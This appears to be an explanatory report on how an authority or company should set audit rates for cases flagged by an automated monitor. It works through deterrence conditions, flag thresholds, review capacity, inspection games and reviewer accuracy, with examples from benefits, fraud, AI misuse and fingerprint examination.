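# Setting audit rates for AI systems when automated flags are informative but costly to review

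## What an audit regime with automated flags has to decide

An audit regime is a set of rules under which an authority or company selects some of the cases it supervises, pays experts to examine them, and penalises the violations they find. Tax agencies, benefit offices, hospitals and banks run such regimes because they cannot examine every return, claim or record. Increasingly, software makes the first selection. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS, 2024) reported that a growing number of government agencies were using AI systems in regulatory enforcement. Companies that offer AI systems also use software to watch for misuse by customers and misbehaviour by the systems. The software can flag far more cases than the experts have time to examine, so the authority or company has to decide what share of the flagged cases to review, and whether to review any unflagged ones.

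### From behaviour to penalty

A party can either comply with a rule or violate it. An automated monitor scans the party's behaviour, or a trace of it such as a log or an application form, and raises a flag if the case may be a violation. Expert reviewers then examine some of the cases. This examination, called the audit, is the expensive step. It ends in either a clearance or a conviction, which is a finding of violation that carries a penalty. A conviction in this sense need not come from a court; for example, a bank that closes an account for fraud has convicted the account holder.

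When the auditor is a regulator, the audited parties are citizens or firms, such as AI developers, the reviewers are inspectors or caseworkers, and a statute usually limits the penalty. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses the example of Supplemental Security Income, a US programme that pays monthly cash to people who, among other requirements, claim less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency can check only a fraction of claims because verifying all of them would cost too much. The paper presents human audits of a limited number of AI-flagged applicants as an alternative to letting an AI system approve or deny benefits by itself. Parking enforcement is a similar, smaller-scale example. AI tools help understaffed cities issue tickets, and experts quoted in Rutgers University's *Human review, responsibility should be the ‘core feature’ of AI solutions*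 (2026) consider well-trained human reviewers critical to approving them.

A company may audit employees, customers or software. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) considers a hospital that checks whether its employees have violated patients' privacy when opening their records. A violation damages the hospital's reputation and can require costly notifications, while each inspection takes up a human auditor's time. A company that deploys AI faces the same trade-off with customers who may misuse a model, and with AI agents, which are programs that take actions such as placing orders or sending messages on the company's behalf. When agents take more actions than reviewers can check, the company buys more review or accepts some residual loss, according to the textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026). Unlike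 a regulator, a company usually cannot fine anyone, but it can close an account, dismiss an employee or withdraw an agent's permissions.

Ten quantities describe the chain, whoever the auditor is.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| t | True-flag rate | Probability that the monitor flags a violating case |
| f | False-flag rate | Probability that the monitor flags a compliant case |
| a1 | Audit rate, flagged | Share of flagged cases that reviewers audit |
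| a0 | Audit rate, unflagged | Share of unflagged cases that reviewers audit |
| d | Detection rate | Probability that reviewers convict an audited violator |
| e | False-conviction rate | Probability that reviewers convict an audited party that complied |
| g | Gain | What a violator gains by violating |
| S | Penalty | What a conviction costs the convicted party |
| c | Review cost | Cost of one expert review |
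| w | Wrongful-conviction cost | Social cost of convicting one compliant party |

The monitor misses a share 1 − t of violations and flags a share f of compliant cases. Reviewers also make both kinds of error, clearing a share 1 − d of the violators they examine and convicting a share e of the compliant parties they examine. An audit is normally more accurate than a flag and costs more, but someone still has to measure its error rates.

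### What a flag is worth

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 cases are violations, and that the monitor flags 80% of violations (t = 0.8) and 5% of compliant cases (f = 0.05). It then flags 80 of the 100 violations and 495 of the 9,900 compliant cases, so about 14% of the 575 flagged cases are violations.

The monitor in this example is quite informative. It is 16 times as likely to flag a violator as a compliant party, and violations are about 65 times as common among flagged cases as among unflagged ones, where 20 remain in a pool of 9,425. Only 14% of flags are correct because the base rate, the share of violators in the whole population, is low. There are 99 compliant parties for every violator, so a small error rate on compliant parties produces more flags than a high success rate on violators. If v is the base rate, the share of flags that are correct is tv / (tv + f(1 − v)), which changes a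 great deal with v even when the monitor stays the same.

| Violators among 10,000 cases | Violators flagged | Compliant parties flagged | Share of flags that are violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 100 (1%) | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |
| 0 | 0 | 500 | 0% |

The phrase "false positive rate" can be confusing because people use it both for the share of alerts that are false and for f, the share of non-violators that are flagged. Lee (2025), a compliance consultant, reports in *Teaching Machines to Spot What Matters* false positive rates above 90% for compliance alerts at some financial institutions. That figure appears to be the share of alerts that are false. In the example with 1% violators, that share is 86%, while f is only 5%. To reduce it to half, a monitor with the same t would need an f of about 0.8%.

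A flag therefore cannot serve as a verdict. An auditor who penalised every flagged party would punish about six compliant parties for each violator. Expert review improves on this only to the extent that reviewers avoid convicting compliant parties. If they audit all 575 flagged cases, they convict 80 × d violators and 495 × e compliant parties, so wrongful convictions outnumber correct ones when e exceeds about 0.16 × d.

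False flags also use up reviewers' time. The review load, the share of all compliant cases that are audited, is 5% if the auditor examines every flag and nothing else, and those 495 audits make up most of the reviewers' work. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) study this problem in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, using a theoretical model of a regulator and a firm that can redesign its conduct after each sanction. They find that below a certain level of investment, more intensive monitoring can add to the regulator's workload without reducing total harm. They conclude that where human review capacity is the bottleneck, the AI system's false positive rate matters as much as how intensively it detects.

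### Catching violators and deterring them

An auditor may want to catch violators or to deter violations. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) define a separate objective for each aim, for a firm, such as a lender, that scores applicants and checks whether some of their claims are fake. Under the deterrence objective, the firm earns credit only for applicants who stop faking, while the outcome objective also counts the fakers it catches.

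A small numerical example from Das and colleagues, in which audits make no errors, shows how much these aims can differ. Half of the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. Anyone who falsely claims the higher payment and is audited pays a penalty of 4. An applicant entitled to the lower payment gets 1 by telling the truth and, on average, 2 − 4p by lying, where p is the share of high claims that the agency audits. Lying is more profitable as long as p is below one quarter. With p at 24%, all the lower-entitlement applicants lie, so half of the high claims are false and half of the audits find a violation. With p at 26%, nobody lies and the audits find nothing, but the agency's average net benefit per applicant rises from 0.24 to 1.87, given the example's values and audit costs.

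Anyone who judged the agency by the share of its audits that find a violation would prefer the first policy, even though it is much worse than the second. In practice the change would usually be less abrupt, because people differ in what they stand to gain and lose, but the direction is the same. If a new policy cuts the violation rate from 10% to 1% and the monitor does not change, the share of flags that are correct falls from 64% to 14%, as the table above shows. The monitor then looks worse and the reviewers seem to be doing little, because the auditor has succeeded in reducing violations.

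An audit may find nothing because deterrence works, because reviewers cannot recognise a violation (a d close to zero), or because reviewers examine only flagged cases and violators have learned to avoid the flag. To tell these apart, the auditor needs separate evidence of how common violations are and how often reviewers recognise one.

A well-chosen policy can also leave some violations undeterred. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti consider applicants who differ in how much they lose when caught, and a firm that can set only one audit rate for everybody. The rate deters those with the most to lose. A higher rate would deter more people, but beyond some point the extra audits cost more than the prevented fakes are worth, so the best policy stops there and tolerates the rest. Whether a firm that also values catching fakers should audit more than this depends on the population. Extra audits catch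 more of the people who go on faking, but the case for a higher rate is weakened because deterring a faker is worth less when the firm already had some chance of catching them.

### Choosing rules when people respond to them

The economist Gary Becker gave the reasoning behind deterrence its modern form. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in other activities. Offenders may have the same basic motivation as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose. Offences should therefore become rarer when either the probability of conviction or the punishment rises. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (Becker, 1992), he recalled that he began to think about crime when he was late for a student's examination at Columbia University. He weighed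 the chance and size of a fine against the price of a car park, and parked on the street. As he walked to the examination, it occurred to him that the city had probably made a similar analysis, and that the frequency of its inspections should depend on how it expected drivers like him to calculate.

Darapaneni and colleagues apply the same calculation to a company under India's data protection law. In their example, compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, while a sanction costs 3.5 billion rupees in fines and lost reputation. Violating the law is cheaper only if the annual probability of a breach that leads to a sanction is below about 3%. The figures are illustrative, but they show why the probability of detection can matter more than the size of the fine when penalties are this large.

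This simple comparison leaves out the risk that a compliant party is penalized by mistake. When reviewers can make mistakes, deterrence requires that violating raise the expected penalty by at least the gain g. If the monitor flagged violators and compliant parties at the same rate, and reviewers convicted them at the same rate, even frequent penalties would not deter violations.

For most purposes, it is reasonable to treat the penalty S as given and ask how much auditing it requires. A harsher penalty could in principle replace some auditing, since deterrence depends on both probability and penalty. Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, society can lower the probability of conviction, raise the punishment in proportion, and save on police and courts without any increase in offences. But wrongful convictions do more damage when the penalty is severe. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti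 find that a firm which does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties with little detection, while a planner who counts that harm prefers the opposite. Statutes and limited liability also cap the penalty an auditor can impose.

Setting audit rates is a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economic theory that looks for the rules that best attain a given objective, as Nobel Prize Outreach explains in *Mechanism design theory*. In an audit regime with flags, the rules are mainly the two audit rates, a1 and a0, and the designer has to compare possible rates by how people will behave once they know them. Sending reviewers wherever violations were most common last year would solve a different problem, because people were then responding to last year's rules.

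The approach also requires commitment, meaning that the auditor can announce a policy and keep to it even when nobody is breaking the rules. In the benefits example above, an agency that audits 26% of high claims pays for every audit and recovers nothing. If it could reconsider each month, it would save money by stopping, and applicants who foresaw this would start to lie again. Blocki and colleagues therefore use a Stackelberg game, in which the auditor moves first and the other side responds. They argue that this gives the auditor a better result than a game without commitment, and that it suits situations in which violators learn the audit strategy by observation or the auditor publishes it. They also think an audit policy, like encryption, should still work when the people it is meant to restrain know exactly how it operates.

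## How to compute the audit rate

Suppose a company gives 10,000 customers access to an AI model and closes the accounts of those who use it for fraud. All 10,000 now comply, and the company wants to keep it that way with as little review as possible. Its monitor flags a violating account with probability t = 0.8 and a compliant one with probability f = 0.05. When its reviewers examine an account, they convict a violator with probability d = 0.7 and a compliant customer with probability e = 0.02. The company and its numbers are illustrative, as are the results computed from them. The derivation is this report's own except where it names a source.

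### The deterrence condition

A violator can lose the account in two ways. The monitor may flag it, in which case reviewers audit it with probability a1, or the monitor may miss it and reviewers may pick it anyway, with probability a0. An audit of a violator leads to a conviction with probability d, so the overall chance of conviction is d[t·a1 + (1 − t)a0]. A compliant customer runs a risk too, equal to e[f·a1 + (1 − f)a0]. Violating therefore raises the expected penalty by S times the difference between these probabilities. If violators keep their gain g even when convicted, violating does not pay as long as the increase is at least g. Dividing by S and collecting terms gives the deterrence condition:

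a1(dt − ef) + a0[d(1 − t) − e(1 − f)] ≥ g/S

The left side is how much violating raises a customer's probability of conviction. The right side is the gain from violating as a fraction of the penalty. With the company's numbers, the condition becomes 0.559·a1 + 0.121·a0 ≥ g/S. If losing the account would hurt a customer four times as much as fraud would benefit them, g/S is 0.25, and the audits must make a violator's chance of conviction at least 25 percentage points higher than a compliant customer's.

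*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives a closely related condition for arms control treaties. A state that has signed a treaty gains if it cheats undetected, suffers sanctions if inspectors catch it, and suffers a smaller loss if they raise a false alarm while it complies. It prefers to comply if the expected loss from false alarms is smaller than the expected net loss from cheating. The model has no separate monitor, so a single false-alarm probability and a single probability of missing a violation replace t, f, d and e.

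The condition does not depend on the share of violators in the population, although that share largely determines how many flags are correct. Each customer compares the consequences of violating with those of complying, and the number of other violators does not affect this comparison as long as the audit rates stay fixed. A monitor can therefore support deterrence even if nearly all its flags are false.

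When the condition holds, everyone complies and every audit falls on a compliant customer. Reviewers then audit a share f·a1 + (1 − f)a0 of all accounts, which is the review load. Each of these audits costs c in reviewers' time and, with probability e, leads to a wrongful conviction that costs society w. The cost per compliant case is therefore:

(c + ew)[f·a1 + (1 − f)a0]

If wrongly closing an account does as much harm as 100 reviews cost, each audit costs 3c, which is c for the review plus 2c for the risk of a wrongful closure. The total cost is the load multiplied by c + ew, so the cheapest policy that deters violations is the one with the lowest load, whatever the value of w. But w still affects whether deterrence is worth the cost, since a company could instead tolerate some violations.

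### Flagged cases first

Raising a1, the audit rate for flagged accounts, from zero to one adds 0.559 to the left side of the deterrence condition and 5 percentage points to the review load. Raising a0, the rate for unflagged accounts, from zero to one adds only 0.121 to the condition but 95 points to the load. Auditing flagged accounts therefore provides about 88 times as much deterrence per compliant account reviewed. In general, deterrence per compliant review is dt/f − e for flagged accounts and d(1 − t)/(1 − f) − e for unflagged ones. The first is higher whenever t is greater than f, so the company should start with flagged accounts if its monitor does better than chance. It should add unflagged accounts only if auditing every flagged account does not satisfy the deterrence condition.

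At g/S = 0.25, auditing only flagged accounts is enough. The required audit rate is 0.25 / 0.559, or about 0.45. The monitor flags 500 of the 10,000 compliant accounts, and the reviewers audit 224 of them and wrongly close four or five. Without a monitor, the company would have to choose accounts at random. Each audit would then contribute d − e = 0.68, so the company would need to audit 3,676 accounts and would wrongly close about 74. The monitor reduces the number of audits by a factor of 16, even though all its flags are false.

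At g/S = 0.6, auditing every flag leaves a gap of 0.041. To close it, the company also has to audit about 34% (0.041 / 0.121) of the unflagged accounts, and the load jumps to about 37%.

| g/S | Penalty as a multiple of the gain | a1 | a0 | Accounts reviewed, with flags | Accounts reviewed, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 0.18 | 0 | 89 | 1,471 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 | 224 | 3,676 |
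| 0.50 | 2 | 0.89 | 0 | 447 | 7,353 |
| 0.60 | 1.67 | 1 | 0.34 | 3,719 | 8,824 |
| 0.68 | 1.47 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Raising the left side of the deterrence condition by one percentage point takes about nine extra reviews when g/S is below 0.559 and about 785 when it is above. A company just above this threshold should look for another way to meet the condition before it hires hundreds of reviewers. At g/S = 0.6, for example, raising the detection rate d from 70% to 76% would make flags sufficient again and cut the review load from 37% to about 5%. A panel of reviewers might achieve that, depending on how independent their mistakes are.

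No audit rate deters violations if g/S exceeds d − e, because violating raises a customer's chance of conviction by only that much even when the company reviews every account. In the example, d − e is 0.68, so deterrence is impossible when the penalty is less than about 1.5 times the gain. If e rose above about 15%, auditing unflagged accounts would weaken deterrence, because compliant customers are much more likely than violators to be unflagged. The company should then audit only flagged accounts, and violating would raise a customer's chance of conviction by at most dt − ef.

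Auditing more than the condition requires costs money and produces more wrongful convictions without changing anyone's behaviour. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti likewise find that, when audits have false positives, welfare is highest at the level of auditing that just deters gaming. A real auditor would still want a margin, because it only has estimates of t, d and g. If the company's reviewers detect 60% of violators instead of 70%, a1 has to be 0.52, so auditing 45% of flags no longer deters violations. Going from 45% to 52% takes 37 more reviews, which is a small cost for protection against overestimating the detection rate.

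### Where to set the flag threshold

Most monitors produce a score, and the company decides how high a score has to be to count as a flag. Suppose a stricter threshold halves the true-flag rate to 0.4 but reduces the false-flag rate to 0.01. At g/S = 0.25, the company then has to audit 89% of flags. But compliant accounts now produce only 100 flags, so it reviews 89 of these accounts instead of 224, and the load falls from 2.2% to 0.9%. The stricter monitor misses more violators but still deters with fewer audits, because a violator is 40 times as likely to be flagged as a compliant customer, up from 16 times.

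The advantage disappears when the company needs more deterrence. At g/S = 0.3, auditing all the flags from the stricter monitor is not quite enough. The company must also audit 5% of the unflagged accounts, which raises its load to 6.0%, compared with 2.7% under the lenient threshold.

The company can do better than either by using both thresholds. This divides the accounts into three bands.

| Score | Share of violators | Share of compliant accounts | Ratio |
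|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 1% | 40 |
| Middle | 40% | 4% | 10 |
| Low | 20% | 95% | 0.2 |

At g/S = 0.3, the company should audit every account in the high band and about 7% of those in the middle band. That comes to 129 accounts, a load of 1.3%. The last column shows the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a score is for a violator and for a compliant customer. To deter violations at the lowest load, the company starts with the band that has the highest ratio, works down, and stops when it meets the deterrence condition.

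The same rule appears in statistics as the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Among all tests with a given false-alarm probability, the one most likely to detect a real effect raises the alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds a cutoff, with a random choice at the cutoff if necessary. Here an alarm is an audit, the false-alarm probability is the review load, and the probability of detection is a violator's chance of an audit. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995), a survey of game theory applied to inspections, also treats the general inspection problem as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing.

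*Optimal Auditing with Scoring* (Dionne, Giuliano and Picard, 2009) derives a rule of this form for insurance fraud. In its model, policyholders who have had no accident may still file a claim, and they differ in how guilty they would feel about it. Each claim comes with warning signs that the claimant cannot control. The insurer ranks combinations of signs by likelihood ratio, and an investigation always reveals the truth. To minimise the combined cost of investigations and undetected fraud, the insurer should investigate every claim above a cutoff and pay every claim below it. It may need to choose at random which claims exactly at the cutoff to investigate.

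This result reconciles the random audits that theory recommends with the practice of insurers, who tend to investigate certain kinds of claim systematically and pay the others. Theory recommends random audits because an insurer that investigated every claim could save money by investigating slightly fewer without encouraging fraud. Dionne and colleagues point out that a systematic rule is still random from the claimant's side, because the claimant does not know which warning signs the claim will show. Similarly, a company with a finely graded score can audit its most suspicious flags instead of choosing among them at random.

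This rule minimises the load only if violators have similar gains and penalties whatever score they receive. If the most lucrative frauds tended to produce low scores, a rule that ignored low scores would not deter them. Reviewers must also be about equally accurate across the bands, and each review must cost about the same. If accuracy or cost varies, the company should rank the bands by deterrence per unit of cost instead of by likelihood ratio alone.

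The other important assumption is that violators cannot learn to lower their scores. Suppose a violator triggered flags no more often than a compliant customer. With the original threshold and an audit rate of 45%, violating would then raise their chance of conviction by only 1.5 percentage points, instead of 25. The rule of Dionne and colleagues still works when violators can manipulate the warning signs to some extent, but a different policy is needed if they can easily evade the monitor.

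Dionne and colleagues also find that the best cutoff can differ between groups of policyholders. The insurer should investigate more readily in groups where fraud is more common and responds more strongly to the chance of detection. The frequency of fraud matters in their model because some policyholders may still cheat under the best policy. In the company's case, every customer has the same gain, so the policy deters all of them or none.

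A cutoff also needs updating. In *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets*, Bhatt and Sharma (2026) studied 46,564 Bitcoin transactions labelled as licit or illicit. The illicit share fell from 14.3% in the early periods to 5.3% in the later ones. They trained a simple classifier on past transactions, chose the cutoff that minimised a weighted sum of missed and false flags, and applied it to later transactions. The resulting losses were often close to double, or more than double, those of a cutoff chosen with hindsight. Nobody could choose that cutoff in advance, but the comparison shows how quickly a cutoff can become outdated even when the classifier still ranks transactions well.

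Part of this problem is specific to Bhatt and Sharma's objective. They take the number of violations as given, so their best threshold changes with the illicit share, which does not appear in the deterrence condition. A change in how violators or compliant customers score would also matter for deterrence, because it would change t and f.

### A cap on review capacity

So far the company has been able to buy as many reviews as it needs. Suppose its reviewers can handle only 200 accounts in each period. With the original threshold they can audit 40% of the 500 flags, which is not enough at g/S = 0.25. The stricter threshold needs only 89 reviews, which they can handle without the company hiring anyone.

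A cap on reviews can also allow fraud to spread. Suppose that the reviewers can handle 300 accounts and that the company keeps the original threshold. Deterrence takes only 224 reviews when everyone complies, but violators trigger many more flags than compliant customers do. If all 10,000 customers committed fraud, the monitor would flag 8,000 of them, the reviewers could audit fewer than 4% of the flags, and customers would gain by violating. Full compliance and universal fraud would therefore both be equilibria, meaning that no single customer would have a reason to deviate. If more than about 2.3% of customers start violating, perhaps because of a rumour that the company has stopped checking, the audit rate falls below 45% and others have a reason to join them.

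Bond and Hagerty (2009) analyse this kind of situation in *Preventing crime waves*. They observe that tax agencies, regulators and police forces depend on trained staff and cannot expand quickly. In their model, an authority watches two people through noisy signals but can investigate only one of them. If one person offends, the other is less likely to be investigated, so for some preferences there is one equilibrium without crime and another with severe crime. Investigating whoever produces the higher signal maximises the chance of the crime-free equilibrium and minimises the chance of the severe-crime one.

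To rule out the bad equilibrium altogether with the original threshold, the company would need capacity for about 3,580 reviews, 16 times what it uses when everyone complies. A stricter threshold would give some protection without adding capacity. With t = 0.4 and f = 0.01, the same 300 reviews would keep violating unprofitable until about 6% of customers were doing it. Das and colleagues are similarly cautious in their model of benefit claims, where they judge each audit policy by the worst equilibrium that claimants could reach under it.

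A cap also makes the calculation harder when violators can choose among several methods. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti consider applicants who can fake different claims, such as income or assets. Checking one claim more often achieves nothing if the applicant can fake another, so the firm has to decide which combinations to cover. They prove that finding the best allocation under a fixed cap on inspections is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves large cases efficiently. If the firm instead pays for each inspection and values only deterrence, the problem can be solved efficiently.

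### An auditor that cannot commit

The policy of auditing 45% of flags depends on commitment, because all 224 reviews fall on compliant customers and so find no violations. Without commitment, the two sides play an inspection game, in which each chooses its best response to the other.

Suppose convicting a violator is worth 20c to the company, and ignore wrongful convictions. Without flags, a random audit costs c and brings in 20c × d × v on average, where v is the share of accounts that are violating. The audit pays for itself if v exceeds 1/14, or about 7.1%. If violations were rarer, the company would stop auditing and more customers would violate. If they were more common, it would audit everyone, and at g/S = 0.25 nobody would violate. The only equilibrium is therefore mixed, with both sides behaving unpredictably. Violations settle at 7.1%, and the company audits 37% of accounts, just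 enough to leave customers indifferent between violating and complying.

With flags, the company needs a 1/14 probability of violation only among the accounts it audits. Flags are 16 times as likely for violators, so the probability among flagged accounts reaches 1/14 when only 0.5% of all accounts are in violation. In general, the odds of violation settle at (f/t) × c/(dB − c), where B is the value of a conviction to the auditor. At those odds, auditing unflagged accounts is not worthwhile. The company audits 45% of flags, as it did under commitment, but about 48 of its 10,000 customers now commit fraud.

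Commitment is valuable because it would prevent those 48 violations. In the mixed equilibrium, audits save exactly as much as they cost, so the company's net loss equals the harm that the violations do. If each violation does harm worth 20c, the loss is about 960c per period. An announced audit policy that the company always carried out would prevent the violations at a cost of 224c.

The penalty does not appear in the formula for the violation rate. If it doubled from four to eight times the gain, the company would audit 22% of flags instead of 45%, and violations would remain at 0.5%. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, made this result well known through a game between police and the public. He wrote that deciding whether to go out without an umbrella is a problem of decision theory, because the probability of rain does not depend on what people do. But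 a driver deciding whether to speed faces police who respond to how many people speed. Tsebelis used the name "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating such an opponent like the weather, and he counted Becker's theory of crime as an example.

In his model, a higher fine may well reduce speeding at first. The police then patrol less because there is less speeding to catch, and speeding returns to its previous level. The same happens if the government makes obeying the law more attractive, since that too changes only the public's payoffs. Within this model, the frequency of violations depends on the payoffs of the police. For the company, cheaper reviews, a better monitor or a higher value placed on each conviction would therefore reduce fraud, but a harsher penalty would not.

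The claim provoked a long debate. Tsebelis's main criticism was that policy analysis should use game theory where people respond to each other. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment: Further Reflections on the Counterintuitive Results of Mixed Equilibria Games*, judged that this criticism had withstood the commentaries on his work. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, reported the same result as his original claim from two further models, one in which neither side knows everything about the other and one in which both sides have more than two options. He acknowledged that other models of the same game reach different conclusions.

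The company's case shows one reason why conclusions can differ. At g/S = 0.6, violations keep spreading even if the company audits every flag, until about 27% of customers are violating and it becomes worthwhile to audit unflagged accounts too. Raising the penalty enough to bring g/S down to 0.25 makes auditing flagged accounts sufficient and reduces violations to 0.5%. Changing the penalty within either range has no effect on violations, as Tsebelis found, but a change that moves the company from one range to the other has a very large effect.

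The result also depends on who receives the penalty. Avenhaus applies the inspection game to ticket checks on public transport, where the operator keeps the fines. In equilibrium, the operator checks a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine, and the share who travel without a ticket equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. If the fare is €3, the fine €60 and the cost of a check €1.20, the operator checks 5% of passengers and 2% do not pay. Doubling the fine halves both figures. The share who do not pay falls because the operator earns more from each passenger it catches. A company that closes an account collects nothing, so its position is closer to that of the police in Tsebelis's model.

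Avenhaus compared the formula's predictions with ticket inspections on the Munich transport network. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors recovered only about half of what they cost. The share of passengers checked was close to what the formula predicted, but in equilibrium the fines should have covered the whole cost. Avenhaus suggested that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors in time, and that inspectors took too little account of differences in when and how often people travel. If so, habitual violators faced a lower detection rate than the average passenger.

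An inspector does better with the same audit rate if it can commit to that rate. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) shows this for inspections spread over several periods. If the inspector announces its random schedule and is bound by it, the other side acts legally as long as inspections remain, whereas the same schedule without the announcement leads to a mixture of legal and illegal behaviour. Avenhaus obtains a similar result for arms control when an inspector always inspects and announces how sensitive its test will be. The inspector's best choice is the lowest false-alarm rate at which the state has no reason to cheat, and the state then complies even though it is indifferent between complying and cheating.

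Keeping to an announced policy also depends on how reviewers are paid. Dionne and colleagues conclude that an insurer's need to investigate some claims at a loss should affect how it rewards its investigators. A company that paid reviewers only for convictions would give them little reason to keep reviewing once deterrence worked. It could instead pay them for completed reviews and check the accuracy of those reviews separately. A permanent staff also makes an announced audit rate more credible, because cancelling reviews saves little once the salaries are paid, although the same fixed capacity makes crime waves possible.

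The mixed equilibrium may be hard to reach. Tsebelis argued that people need not be perfectly rational to reach it, and that adapting to whatever worked better in the last period can be enough. But *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies the same game with AI models as both the audited party and the auditor, and finds that the equilibrium is in general not stable.

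### Higher penalties and fewer audits

If an auditor can commit, a higher penalty saves money. If the company could raise the penalty from four to 40 times the gain, it would have to audit only 4.5% of flags, or 22 accounts instead of 224, to give customers the same reason to comply. This is Becker's case for severe penalties and rare audits, and the deterrence condition sets no upper limit on the penalty. Das and colleagues find that when audits never make mistakes, a higher penalty can only benefit the auditor and society. In practice, there are several reasons to keep the penalty well below the maximum.

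The simplest limit on S is that people can lose only what they have. A fine larger than someone's wealth deters no more than a fine equal to it, and a customer whose account is closed loses only what the account was worth. If customers can easily open another account, S may be small even if the company announces strict penalties. If S falls below 1.5 times the gain, no audit rate will deter them.

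Another objection is that severe penalties make each wrongful conviction worse, but rarer audits also make wrongful convictions less frequent. In the example, a tenfold penalty reduces wrongful closures from about 4.5 per period to 0.45. If the harm of a wrongful conviction is proportional to the penalty, the total harm does not change, and Becker's argument for the higher penalty still holds because fewer audits save review costs. Total harm rises if the harm of each wrongful conviction grows faster than the penalty. That is plausible for many penalties, since a permanent ban that ends someone's business may be more than ten times as harmful as a suspension that costs a tenth of the revenue. If harm rose with the square of the penalty, the tenfold increase would make total harm ten times as large.

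Another objection is that some violators can choose between a minor and a serious offence. Suppose that minor fraud brings in 0.25S and serious fraud 0.4S, and that both carry the maximum penalty S. Auditing 45% of flags removes the profit from minor fraud but leaves a profit of 0.15S on serious fraud, so anyone who would have committed minor fraud has a reason to commit serious fraud instead. Bond and Hagerty give the standard example of what economists call marginal deterrence, in which robbery must carry a lighter sentence than murder to give robbers a reason not to kill.

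The usual reply is that an auditor can keep both penalties at the maximum and vary the audit rate instead. If the monitor can distinguish the two kinds of fraud, the company can audit 45% of the flags for minor fraud and 72% of those for serious fraud. Bond and Hagerty object that this saves no money when the number of reviewers is fixed in advance, because the company pays them however many minor cases it audits. They find that reducing the penalty for moderate offences has benefits but also tempts people who would otherwise have complied. In a crime wave, there is always some reduction that does more good than harm. When crime is low, the harm is often greater, and maximum penalties for both offences can be the better policy.

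## How often expert reviewers are right, and what a panel adds

The audit rates computed so far depend on the detection rate d and the false-conviction rate e. A company can't estimate either from its ordinary caseload, because it knows which accounts its reviewers closed but not which of those customers had committed fraud. It needs cases whose true status it already knows. Forensic science has a well-developed version of this method, in which researchers give fingerprint examiners prints of known origin and count the mistakes.

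### Testing reviewers on cases of known status

A fingerprint examiner compares a latent print, left unintentionally at a crime scene, with a clearer print from a known person. The examiner can identify the two as coming from the same finger, exclude that possibility, or call the comparison inconclusive. If the latent print is too poor to use, the examiner declares it of no value and makes no comparison. An identification corresponds to a conviction in an audit.

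In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744. In 520 of the pairs, both prints came from the same finger. The other 224 were difficult non-matches, which the researchers found by searching an FBI database of more than 58 million people. The examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of non-matching prints, a rate of 0.1%. They wrongly excluded 7.5% of the matching pairs they compared. Although 85% of the examiners made at least one wrongful exclusion, 65% of participants said they were unaware of having made one since their training. Reviewers' own estimates of how often they are wrong therefore can't replace testing them.

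*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a follow-up with 156 examiners, who each received 20 matching and 80 non-matching pairs. The researchers did not tell the examiners this proportion, according to *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026).

| Examiner's response | Matching pairs | Non-matching pairs |
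|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| No value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

In audit terms, d was 62.6% and e was 0.2%. Someone who saw only the 4.2% of wrongful exclusions might put d at 96%, which would be far too high. Forensic scientists disagree about how to score inconclusive answers. In Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026), the statistician Maria Cuellar criticises studies of firearms examiners that count inconclusive answers as correct. In an audit, the right score depends on what happens to the case next. If an inconclusive review leaves the account open, it deters no more than a clearance does, so the company should count it as a miss when the customer was a violator.

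The detection rate also depends on the cases. In the 2011 test, which deliberately included poor prints, examiners on average identified only about 32% of matching pairs. An audit body should therefore test reviewers on cases like those they will audit, mostly flagged ones. Compliant accounts that trigger a flag probably look more like fraud than other compliant accounts, so a test on ordinary accounts would underestimate e. Ulery and colleagues raise the same concern about database searches, which return the most similar prints and so may make mistakes more likely. The follow-up used a larger database that can return closer non-matches, but Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that false identifications had become more common.

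An average can hide a very inaccurate reviewer. One participant made 13 of the 23 false identifications in the follow-up, according to the notes for the podcast episode *Noblis-FBI Black Box 2 Fingerprint Study* (2025). If that person completed all 80 non-matching pairs, their e was about 16%. Errors were also concentrated in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, a test of 173 examiners in which about four in five made no false match or false exclusion.

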